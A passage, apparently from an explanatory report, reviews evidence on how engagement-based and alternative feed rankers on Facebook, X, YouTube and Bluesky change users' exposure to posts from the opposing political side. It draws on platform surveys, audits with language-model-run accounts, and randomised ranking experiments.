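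Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they rank political and health content. These rules can change again. Meta's current policy, for example, allows it to recommend political posts from accounts that users do not follow. The amount of outgroup content on Facebook can therefore rise or fall with company policy even if users' behaviour stays the same.

### Asking users about posts

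Surveys come closest to asking people what they want. A platform picks a small random sample of posts and asks the users who see them a question, such as whether the post was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already doing this.

YouTube asks viewers what they thought of a video and uses predicted answers in its ranking. One version of its survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". The scale is lopsided because most people choose four or five on ordinary five-point scales, which makes it hard to tell a decent video from an excellent one.

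The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. The models also use engagement data as an input, so adding a predicted "worth your time" score to a ranker might mostly duplicate, in weaker form, the information it already gets from clicks.

Even so, weak predictions can change a feed when a platform applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

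For outgroup content, the choice of survey question matters as much as the choice of ranking model. When Twitter users were asked in a 2022 experiment whether they wanted more tweets like the ones in their feeds, they rated political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. A ranker that followed those answers would show less politics from either side. Our Democrat might tell the platform that she does not want more posts like the propane user's, but also that his post taught her something. The first answer would move his next post down her feed, and the second would move it up.

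Cunningham and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of a survey question noticeably change users' answers. Users respond differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. A company can therefore choose a question whose answers support a decision it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees have said the company settled on asking whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation.

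### Quality scores and the long run

Platforms also score posts for clickbait, abuse or unreliable sources. Workshop participants reported that engaging posts were often low in quality, especially in politics and health. Quality scoring is therefore likely to demote engaging political posts more than engaging posts on most other topics.

Whether demoting misinformation removes ingroup or outgroup posts depends on the user. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that conservatives see more misinformation in their feeds. If much of it comes from conservative accounts, demoting it removes ingroup posts from Republicans' feeds and outgroup posts from the feeds of any Democrats who would have seen them.

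A different kind of quality score measures whether content draws engagement from a politically diverse audience. Facebook found in 2020 that such content tended to be better, with less bullying in the comments. A ranker that rewards diverse engagement would raise outgroup posts, but only those that the user's own side also responds to. The propane user's account could benefit, and so might a joke that Republicans like and Democrats attack, unless the platform checks what kind of engagement the joke got.

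Adding quality scores to a ranker tends to reduce engagement at first but can increase it later. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranker with fewer quality scores. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and later exceeded that of the comparison group.

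These results matter because companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. A team that stopped its test after two weeks would have concluded that clickbait was good for Facebook. A team could make the same mistake with outgroup content if people enjoy arguing with opponents for a few days and then tire of the app. Levy's participants who followed opposing outlets seemed to use Facebook a little less. If that effect is real and persists, a platform that optimised for people coming back would show less outgroup content than one that optimised for clicks.

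### Engagement under another name

Retention means whether people keep coming back. It differs from engagement with a post, but the evidence so far gives platforms little reason to stop using engagement to predict it. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly time order in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Workshop participants thought that longer and more effortful forms of engagement, such as long comments, were the best guide to retention. Optimising for retention could therefore give more weight to arguments with the other side, at least until users tire of them.

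Viewing time counts as engagement under any definition. YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012, and it lost clicks in the short term but gained retention. In October 2026 Musk said that X was developing models to predict more accurately how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). A careful explanation might do better under such a ranker than under one that rewards replies. But FlipFeed's volunteers also browsed opposing feeds for longer. At X's August rate of 0.004 points a second, their extra 27.4 seconds would add 0.11 points if they had spent them all on one post, which is about what X gives for a 2% chance of a reply. If X raised that rate, the extra browsing time would count for more in the ranking.

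Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" and X's friend bonus also reward engagement, but they favour engagement with particular people. They make an engaging post from the other side less likely to be shown if it comes from a stranger, and may make it more likely to be shown if it comes from a friend.

The inference from high engagement to over-serving fails more clearly where a signal can push a post down however much the user engages with it. Predicted dislikes, stricter filters for strangers' posts and Facebook's 2021 rule on political posts all do this. Surveys can too, when the answers differ from what engagement would have predicted. All of these probably reduce outgroup content for a typical partisan, although none of the companies has published a breakdown by political side.

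Less outgroup content need not mean less understanding. In 2022, Facebook tested a ranker that predicted dislikes from light signals such as closing a post. Few people give such signals, and negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. But adding the prediction raised survey ratings of whether posts helped people "to understand political issues" by 3.9%, and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussion by 4.3%. It also reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. These are users' own ratings, and understanding an issue is not the same as understanding why opponents hold their views. Still, the test is direct evidence from a live platform that Facebook's ranker had been producing less political understanding than it could, and that using a signal of what people did not want helped to increase it.

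Because the ranker combines all these signals into one score, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one measures their combined effect. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, the chronological feed contained 70% more material from untrustworthy sources because it lacked the ranker's quality terms as well as its engagement predictions. If a ranked feed contains more outgroup content than the Following feed, the reason may be engagement or any of the other terms.

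## Audits of how much outgroup content live feeds show

In an audit, outside researchers compare a ranked feed with a chronological one without the company's help. They collect the posts at the top of someone's ranked feed and the posts the same person would have seen newest first, then calculate the share of each set that comes from the other side. The amplification ratio is the ranked feed's share divided by the chronological feed's share. If outgroup posts make up 6% of our Democrat's For You feed and 4% of her Following feed, the ratio is 1.5. She could tell from this that the ranked feed shows her more of the other side, but she couldn't tell why it does.

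### More tweets from the other side in 2023

The audit closest to the question is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while an overlay kept the person from reading them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

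For each tweet, participants said whether it was about a political or social issue. If it was, they placed it on a five-point scale from far left to far right. The table shows how the political tweets divided. The moderate row is the remainder after subtracting the other two rows.

| Political tweets | Newest first | Ranked | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the participant's side | 48% | 50% | 1.04 |
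| From the other side | 11% | 16% | 1.45 |
| Moderate | 41% | 34% | 0.83 |

Outgroup tweets made up a nearly 50% larger share of the ranked feed than of the newest-first feed, while the ingroup's share was almost the same and the share of moderate tweets was smaller. This is the clearest evidence that a live ranked feed has shown people more of the other side than the accounts they chose to follow would have. The ranked feed was still mostly congenial, with about three ingroup tweets for every outgroup tweet, compared with more than four in the newest-first feed.

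The change is smaller as a share of all the tweets people see. If 30 of every 100 tweets in each feed were political (an invented figure), outgroup tweets would rise from 3.3 to 4.8 per 100, or about one extra in every 70 tweets.

Milli and colleagues classified tweets by the political leaning participants saw in them rather than by the author's politics. The two usually match, but quote tweets are harder to classify. Participants rated both the quoting tweet and the quoted one, so a Democrat mocking a Republican's tweet would add one tweet to each side's count. If the ranking algorithm promoted that kind of mockery, some of the extra outgroup tweets would have reached people as quotes in posts from their own side.

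Readers may also misjudge a tweet's politics, so the researchers had GPT-4, a large language model, answer the same questions about the tweets' leaning, emotion and hostility. Its labels gave qualitatively similar results.

### Angrier tweets and colder feelings

About 46% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 38% in the newest-first feed. The share expressing anger was also higher in the ranked feed, at 62% compared with 52%.

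Roughly half of the rise in hostility came from the ranked feed's smaller share of moderate tweets. Participants answered the hostility question only for tweets they had placed on the left or the right, so moderate tweets could not count as hostile. Partisan tweets made up 59% of political tweets in the newest-first feed and 66% in the ranked one. If partisan tweets had been equally hostile in both feeds, the hostile share would still have risen from 38% to about 42.5%. The rest of the rise occurred because the partisan tweets the ranker selected were somewhat more hostile than those it left out.

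After each political tweet, participants said whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. Tweets from the ranked feed made them feel worse about the outgroup, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. The outgroup effect held for left-leaning and right-leaning participants separately.

These are reactions to single tweets and may not last. The audit measured warmth rather than understanding, and it can't establish whether the feed over-served outgroup tweets.

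Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. They rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall than the newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Even so, Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer.

### Sorting the same tweets by what people wanted

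If people don't want these tweets, a platform could rank by stated preference instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets they already had. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. Each person's new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the 20 or so they had rated, with ties broken at random.

Tweets in the new feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing outgroup tweets. The new feed showed less hostility towards participants' own side and about as much towards the other side. Our Democrat's new feed would drop the Republican's joke about the carbon tax but keep the commentator's line about watching the planet burn.

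This result follows partly from the survey's design. A tweet could count as hostile to the left only if the participant had rated it as right-leaning, so removing right-leaning tweets automatically removes hostility to the left. The result is just as real for the reader, but the two findings are nearly the same.

More surprisingly, Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the new feed and Twitter's in how participants felt about either side. If the outgroup's tweets made people feel colder towards it, a feed with fewer of them should have helped. The comparison may have been too imprecise to detect a modest improvement. Much of the coldness may also have come from attacks on the outgroup by the reader's own side, which the new feed kept.

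Ranking by stated preference need not make a feed more one-sided. Many tweets tie on a three-point scale, so the feed depends a lot on how ties are broken. When the researchers broke them in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show more ingroup content than the other feeds. The pool also held only 20 tweets, about half of them chosen by Twitter's ranker. People might welcome a civil tweet like the propane user's, but the pool may not have contained one.

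### Extra posts from a wider pool

The newest-first feed in this audit contained only tweets from accounts the participant followed, while the ranked feed could include tweets from any account. According to Li and Gao, Twitter's 2023 system began with about 1,500 candidate tweets for each feed and drew roughly half of them from accounts the user didn't follow. So the ranked feed differed from the newest-first feed because it ordered tweets by predicted engagement and also drew them from a wider pool.

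The pool could produce the whole increase by itself. Let r be the fraction of political tweets in the ranked feed that come from accounts the user doesn't follow. Then:

outgroup share = (1 − r) × share among followed accounts + r × share among other accounts

Outgroup tweets made up 11% of the political tweets from followed accounts. If r is one half and the share among other accounts is 21%, the formula gives 16%, the share participants saw. The 21% is hypothetical but plausible, because partisans mostly follow their own side and almost any selection of strangers would be more mixed. Even a ranker that scored Republican and Democratic tweets in the same way would then show our Democrat more Republicans than her Following feed does.

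We would expect a rise from 11% to 16% if the second link in the inference holds, but also if the pool is wider. The two explanations overlap somewhat, since our Democrat's angry replies can themselves bring more Republican jokes into the pool.

Despite the confound, the comparison still shows whether people saw more outgroup content in the feed than in the baseline. But anyone who wants to change that amount needs to know the cause, because cutting the weight on replies would do little if the extra tweets came from a more varied set of strangers.

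The newest-first baseline becomes less reliable over time. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. If our Democrat follows a Republican whom the ranker recommended last year, his posts now appear in her newest-first feed too, and auditors will no longer attribute them to the ranker.

### When promoted posts clash with people's values

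In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) held the pool of posts fixed by measuring amplification only among posts from followed accounts, checking which of them the ranker promoted. In September and October 2024 they collected the For You and Following feeds of 715 American X users, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

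One audit of X's ranker examined the values expressed in posts rather than their political side. Each participant filled in a questionnaire based on a psychological theory of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and the security of society. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated that the ranker promoted posts expressing tradition, rule-following and security, and demoted posts expressing care for other people or for nature.

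Epstein and colleagues used rank correlations to compare these results with what participants valued. A correlation of 1 means that the ranker favoured values in exactly the same order as the participant, and −1 means the reverse order. The posts from followed accounts matched participants' values fairly well, at 0.30. The ranker's choices among those posts correlated slightly negatively with participants' values, at −0.15. The table breaks this down by party and adds the values in the posts that participants liked, reposted and replied to.

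| Correlation with participants' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A repeat of the study found the same gap between the parties, with −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Participants in both parties thought the feed suited their values better than it did.

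People were more likely to like and repost posts that fitted their values, except that Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. These correlations don't support Stanford University's broader summary that people engage more with what they disagree with.

Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Epstein and colleagues suggest that they still matter because X weighted them so heavily. Democrats' replies to posts that offend their values could then start the same loop as our Democrat's angry reply about electric cars.

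There is little evidence for it. The engagement data cover 24 hours, in which 149 people liked, reposted or replied to labelled posts 961 times. If 6.8% of those engagements were replies, the bottom row of the table is based on about 65 replies.

The study is also observational. It did not randomly vary how often people replied or how much weight X gave to replies, and the researchers write that the mechanism still needs a causal test. The lead author, Ziv Epstein, gave 404 Media two possible reasons for the gap between the parties. There may be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

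A third possible explanation in the paper is that the ranker may give some credit to posts that are popular across X as a whole. The posts that attracted the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to those of Republicans. The ranker would then promote the same kinds of post to both parties, including to Democrats who had never replied to anyone, and those posts would suit Republicans better.

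A post that clashes with a user's values did not necessarily come from the other political side. If a Democrat ranks caring near the top of her values and the security of society near the bottom, a Democratic mayor's post promising safer streets will clash with her values, while a Republican church group's post about collecting for a food bank will fit them. The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, so many of the promoted posts that clashed with a Democrat's values probably came from other Democrats or had nothing to do with politics.

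Epstein and colleagues kept the pool fixed, and Milli and colleagues counted outgroup posts, but neither study did both. An audit that did both would show whether the ranker ranks the Republicans higher among the accounts our Democrat already follows.

### More right-leaning posts for both sides

Outgroup content can also increase because a ranker promotes one party's posts to everyone. If X promoted right-leaning posts to all its users, Democrats would see more posts from the other side and Republicans would see more from their own. An audit of Democrats alone could not distinguish this from a ranker that shows everyone more of their opponents' posts. FlipFeed has the same problem because its volunteers were mostly left-leaning.

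*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) provides results for both sides, which are needed to separate the two explanations. The researchers set up 1,120 accounts on X and had GPT-4o, a language model, run them from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each account had one of 14 personas, which combined an age, gender, race, education and home city with a political type from a Pew Research Center survey. The model chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. It browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, splitting the time equally between the For You and Following feeds. For every post it decided, acting as the persona, whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on.

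The accounts received more than 200,000 posts. Another language model pipeline labelled each post as left-leaning, right-leaning, politically neutral or not political. The table shows how much more or less common each kind was in the For You feed than in the Following feed, with 95% confidence intervals. A figure of +22.3% corresponds to an amplification ratio of about 1.22.

| | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
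|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | +22.3% (11.5 to 34.2) | +24.5% (16.2 to 37.2) |
| Left-leaning posts | −1.4% (−10.9 to 8.9) | −17.0% (−28.5 to −5.5) |

X's ranked feed over-served outgroup posts to left-leaning accounts but showed right-leaning accounts markedly less from the other side, so it did not over-serve outgroup posts in general.

Averaged across the table's two groups of accounts, right-leaning posts gained 23% and left-leaning posts lost 9%, a difference of about 33 percentage points. When posts are grouped by whether they match the account's own politics, outgroup posts gained about 3% and ingroup posts about 12%. This difference is smaller than the one between right- and left-leaning posts, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if feeds over-served outgroup content.

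Morosini and colleagues also interpret the pattern as a shift that applies to all users, not as personalisation. The shift doesn't show that anyone at X decided to favour the right. Donald Trump had just won an election, and his supporters may have been posting more, or getting more likes from each other. A feed that ranks popular posts higher would then show more of their posts to everybody. This explanation would also fit Epstein and colleagues' finding about which posts were popular across X a few weeks earlier.

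The extra exposure was not large in absolute terms. Across all accounts, right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18.4% of the For You feed. Graham, of Queensland University of Technology, has described a randomised experiment on X with a similar result. The share of right-leaning posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed.

The difference between the two groups was larger for toxic posts, which were 80% more common in the For You feed for left-leaning accounts but showed no significant change for right-leaning ones. This may be because the right-leaning posts X chose for left-leaning accounts were often abusive, but these ratios don't show which side wrote the toxic posts.

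### What accounts that cannot reply leave out

The agents could read replies but not write them. This limits what the audit can show about outgroup content, because engagement would bring in posts from the other side mainly through replies. The agents also could not use muting or blocking, the strongest ways to keep the other side out.

The audit therefore tested what a ranker shows to people who read and like posts but don't argue. It found no general boost to content from the other side for these users. A Democrat who often argues with Republicans might get a very different feed.

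Other features of the design also call for caution. The accounts were new, so the ranker had at most a few weeks of behaviour to learn from. There were only 14 personas, each shared by 80 accounts that followed the same instructions, so the 1,120 accounts provide less evidence than the same number of independent accounts would. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole personas when they calculated the intervals. The For You feed also drew on the wider pool, and Morosini and colleagues say that their ratios reflect everything that changes when someone switches feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

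In an earlier audit, reported in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) used 18 automated accounts that never liked, shared or replied to anything. They ran the accounts during the 2022 midterm elections. Each account first followed one US Senate candidate, then followed more accounts over several weeks. Twice a day the researchers saved the first 50 tweets from both feeds, about 90,000 tweets in all.

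The researchers scored authors from −1 to 1 by how much each retweeted left-leaning or right-leaning accounts. The ranked feed moved the average author shown 0.12 points to the right, whether the account's network leaned left or right. The network made a much larger difference: the average author was about 1.5 points further right in the feeds of accounts with right-leaning networks than in those of accounts with left-leaning networks.

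Since these accounts only followed people, they can't have caused the tilt by arguing with anyone. But a rightward shift in the average doesn't necessarily mean more outgroup posts. For left-leaning accounts, the ranked feed also reduced the share of election-related tweets from 30.5% to 24.9%, so some of the shift could have come from tweets by less partisan authors replacing left-leaning tweets about the election.

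Duskin and colleagues compare their result with two others. In a randomised experiment, researchers inside Twitter had found that the ranked feed amplified right-leaning politicians and news outlets overall. In an audit during the 2024 election, accounts that followed nobody received a feed that leaned right. These accounts had no followed accounts or friends' reposts to shape their feeds, so the lean must have come from what the platform showed by default.

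Could a tilt explain the rise in outgroup tweets in February 2023 as well? Only a small part of it. Of the people in that sample, 56% were Democrats. Suppose everyone else was a Republican, both groups started with 11% outgroup tweets, and Twitter boosted right-leaning tweets by 23% and cut left-leaning ones by 9%, the averages from the 2024 audit. The outgroup share would rise to about 13.6% for Democrats and fall to 10% for Republicans:

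0.56 × 13.6% + 0.44 × 10.0% ≈ 12%

Even this estimate is generous, since the 2024 figures also include a general rise in political posts. The actual share was 16%. The sample was so evenly split that a tilt towards one party would mostly cancel out, so something else must have raised the share.

The wider pool may explain the difference, and so may the habits of real users. Milli and colleagues recruited regular Twitter users, and some of them will have had a history of arguing with the other side, which the 2024 agents could not build up. The platform also changed hands in late 2022 and its ranker kept changing, so I would not expect one number to describe the feed in both years. The two audits are still compatible, because a ranker can favour one party for everybody and also show more posts from opponents to people who respond to them.

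### Facebook and YouTube

On Twitter in 2023, ranking increased outgroup content more than ingroup content. The evidence from Facebook, including Levy's finding on newly followed outlets, suggests the opposite. Duskin and colleagues note that in the 2020 experiment that switched some Facebook users to a roughly chronological feed, the ranked feed contained a higher proportion of content from like-minded sources. It also contained more from opposing sources, but that increase was smaller.

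Differences between the platforms could explain this. Facebook favoured exchanges between friends and family, while Twitter filled much of its ranked feed with posts from strangers and rewarded replies to them. These differences are worth examining because of how the ranking formula works, but nobody has shown that they are the reason.

Results for one outgroup may not hold for another. Milli and colleagues discuss a Facebook study in which ranking by engagement showed users more posts from people of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. The opposite happened with political sides on Twitter, where ranking by engagement showed users fewer posts from their own side and ranking by stated preference showed them more. The researchers suggest that people may favour their own race or religion more by reflex and correct for it when they stop to think, whereas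 many people favour their own political side on reflection too.

On YouTube, researchers have mostly studied whether recommendations lead viewers to extreme channels. Later work found that people often reach those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Extreme content is not necessarily outgroup content, since an extreme conservative channel is ingroup content for a conservative. But the YouTube research matters for every audit that relies on automated accounts, because what people watch depends on both the recommendations they get and the ones they choose. An automated account without a viewer's preferences can give a poor picture of both.

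All the X data in these audits predate the company's 2026 changes to how it weights replies. Those changes would probably have little effect on the tilt, because it already appeared in the feeds of accounts that had never replied to anyone.

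## Experiments that change the ranking and measure people

An audit can show that a ranker adds posts from the other side, but not how those posts affect readers. To measure that effect, researchers have to change the ranking for a randomly chosen group and compare its survey answers with those of a control group. Some have switched a platform's ranker off or on, which changes many features of the feed at once. Others have reordered the platform's feed to promote or demote particular kinds of posts.

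### Switching the ranker off on Facebook

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2020 experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months. Guess also led the separate experiment with HuffPost and Fox News. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives the shares of Facebook content that came from like-minded and opposing sources in each feed. The last row of the table is the remaining share.

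| Sources of Facebook content | Newest first | Ranked | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 48.1% | 53.7% | 1.12 |
| Opposing | 18.7% | 20.7% | 1.11 |
| No clear leaning | 33.2% | 25.6% | 0.77 |

Compared with a newest-first feed, Facebook's ranker raised the shares of content from like-minded and opposing sources by about the same proportion, though the increase in percentage points was larger for like-minded sources. The share from sources without a clear leaning fell. Opposing sources supplied 28% of the partisan content in both feeds. The ranker therefore showed people slightly more from the other side, but it did not favour the other side over their own. These figures cover everything the sources posted, including non-political content such as holiday photographs.

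Guess and colleagues found that switching from a ranked feed to a newest-first one had no significant effect on affective polarisation, views on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues found much the same when they reduced like-minded content on Facebook. Ranking may still affect people, because switching it off changed several things whose effects could offset each other. The newest-first feed contained more political and untrustworthy content, but on Facebook it contained only about half as much uncivil content.

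The experiment also did not end participants' exposure to ranking. Iyer notes that participants who lost the ranked feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank content. Their friends still had ranked feeds, which could influence what those friends passed on.

### Switching it on and off on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's help, which was possible because users can choose between the For You and Following feeds. The researchers asked American users which feed they normally used, randomly assigned each person to one of the two, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had mostly or always kept to the assigned feed.

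Some participants had to change feeds and others kept the one they had, so the design contains two experiments. One tests the effect of switching the ranker on among the 1,206 people who had been using the newest-first feed, and the other tests the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks differences that are significant at the 5% level.

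| Outcome | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching people from the newest-first feed to the ranked feed made them use X more and moved their opinions on current issues to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Switching did not measurably change people's party loyalties or feelings about the two parties.

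A browser extension captured the first 100 posts in the ranked and newest-first feeds of several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds and 5.4% in their newest-first feeds, an amplification ratio of 1.7. Among Republicans and independents, the liberal share was 45.8% in ranked feeds and 47.6% in newest-first feeds. Automated accounts recorded the same tilt towards one party on X in 2024, but these results come from real people's feeds. If Democrats gained no understanding from the extra conservative posts, the ranker over-served them content from the other side, but it did not do this to Republicans.

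The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents. Democrats, who got proportionally far more content from the other side, hardly changed their views, though Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small for reliable comparisons between parties. The study did not measure understanding, so Democrats may have learned something about conservative views without adopting them.

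A ranker can show people more content from the other side while reducing the kind with the best evidence of building understanding. In Levy's experiment, the posts that made the other side's perspective slightly easier to see came from professional news outlets. Across the whole sample, X's ranker cut the share of posts from conservative news outlets from 3.2% to 1.3% and raised the share from conservative activists from 8.4% to 11.0%. The share from liberal outlets also fell, while the share from liberal activists rose.

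### Why switching off does not undo switching on

If a ranked feed changes people's opinions, removing it may not change them back, as Gauthier and colleagues explain. For example, an independent voter who has always used the Following feed might spend seven weeks on For You, where the ranker shows her a conservative activist and she follows him. When she returned to the Following feed, she would still see his posts.

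The data fit this explanation. Among participants who began with the newest-first feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. The researchers also calculated that the newest-first feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

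Most X users had been on the ranked feed for some time before the experiment and had presumably made these follows long ago, so switching the ranker off left much of its influence in place. The same may be true of Facebook. Guess and colleagues tested only what happened when people lost a ranker they were used to, so their results do not rule out that the ranker had affected those people earlier.

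The contrast between switching on and switching off may also arise because people who choose a newest-first feed respond differently to what they see than people who keep the default. Those who choose newest-first are older, better educated and keener on news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the contrast, but the groups could also differ in ways the survey missed. A small sample does not explain the contrast, since three times as many people took part in the switching-off experiment.

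The effect on follows also supports Milli and colleagues' point that the newest-first feed becomes a less reliable baseline as people follow accounts the ranker has shown them.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a ranker on or off cannot show which posts cause an effect. The ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues comes closer because it moved only hostile political posts. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. By this standard, about a third of the political posts in people's ordinary feeds were hostile, or roughly one in ten of all posts.

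Two experiments ran side by side, each with its own control group. After three days with an unchanged feed, 727 people took part in a week-long test of moving hostile posts down, and 529 in a test of moving them up. Moving hostile posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point feeling thermometer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Moving them up made people 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 in short surveys inside the feed, but these changes had gone by the final survey.

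Both intervals nearly reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing because they come from separate groups and point in opposite directions. Most participants also said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The researchers added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Our Democrat would have seen more posts like the commentator's claim that Republicans would watch the planet burn, but no additional jokes from Republicans about the carbon tax. A feed can therefore make people colder towards the other side without showing them more of its posts. In the other experiment, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down regardless of which side had written them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from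 moving down the other side's posts.

Neither change had a significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they posted, liked or shared. People did like a smaller share of posts when hostile ones moved down (4.2%, compared with 5.0% in the control group) and a larger share when hostile ones moved up (5.5%, compared with 4.5%). These gaps could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of engagement from moving hostile posts down.

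### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers who alter X's feed still depend on a ranker they can't see. The social network Bluesky avoids this problem by letting outsiders build feeds for its users. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, and surveyed them every week. They published the results in *Nature* in 2026 as *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*.

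One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the large platforms do, and another showed the newest first. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most active and extreme accounts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes it as making no judgement about content. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, part of the fall in toxicity was a direct result of how the feed was designed.

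*A Detox for Social Media*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, reports that the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight gives an increase of 57.3% for political posts alone after the election. Because the team built all three feeds, this is unusually clear evidence that engagement ranking itself promotes such posts. It does not show that the posts came from the other side, and on a network with mostly left-leaning users, many probably came from Democrats attacking Republicans.

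Participants with the engagement feed hardly ever responded to hostile or emotional posts, and they did not post, like or share significantly more than other participants. A small group of very active users accounted for most of the engagement with extreme posts, so other people's angry replies can lead the algorithm to fill our Democrat's feed with these posts even if she never writes an angry reply herself.

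The engagement feed also made people worse at judging social norms. Their beliefs about how acceptable their network found toxic posts were further from the network's actual views. People with this feed also overestimated how much their network disliked the other political side.

This measure has a clear advantage over FlipFeed's question about understanding because the researchers could check whether participants were right. But someone can know how her network feels about insults without knowing why Republicans oppose a carbon tax, and her network may be mostly people on her own side. Norm accuracy is best treated as evidence that engagement ranking can distort people's picture of others, which would make understanding harder, rather than as a measure of understanding.

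A calmer feed can also mislead people. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking led participants to overestimate how often others posted moralised and emotional political content. Some participants instead had a form of bridging ranking, which favours posts that people on both sides value or that seem likely to reduce division. It showed them less moralised and emotional content, but led them to underestimate how common some of it was. A ranker that hid every furious post by a Republican would give a Democrat a more pleasant but possibly less accurate idea of Republicans.

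### Five rankers over six months

The largest test of bridging ranking is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues held a contest for new ranking methods. Judges chose three entries, and the organisers added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, the rankers changed the top posts in each participant's Facebook, X or Reddit feed.

The two rankers that the organisers added only changed the order of posts and comments. They used language classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. "Uprank Bridging" scored each item by averaging six good qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted points for bad ones:

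score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric covers fearmongering, stereotyping, and the average score for scapegoating, moral outrage and attempts to make people feel they do not belong. Toxicity is the average score from four classifiers, including ones for insults and threats. The table applies the formula to three familiar posts, using invented scores between 0 and 1.

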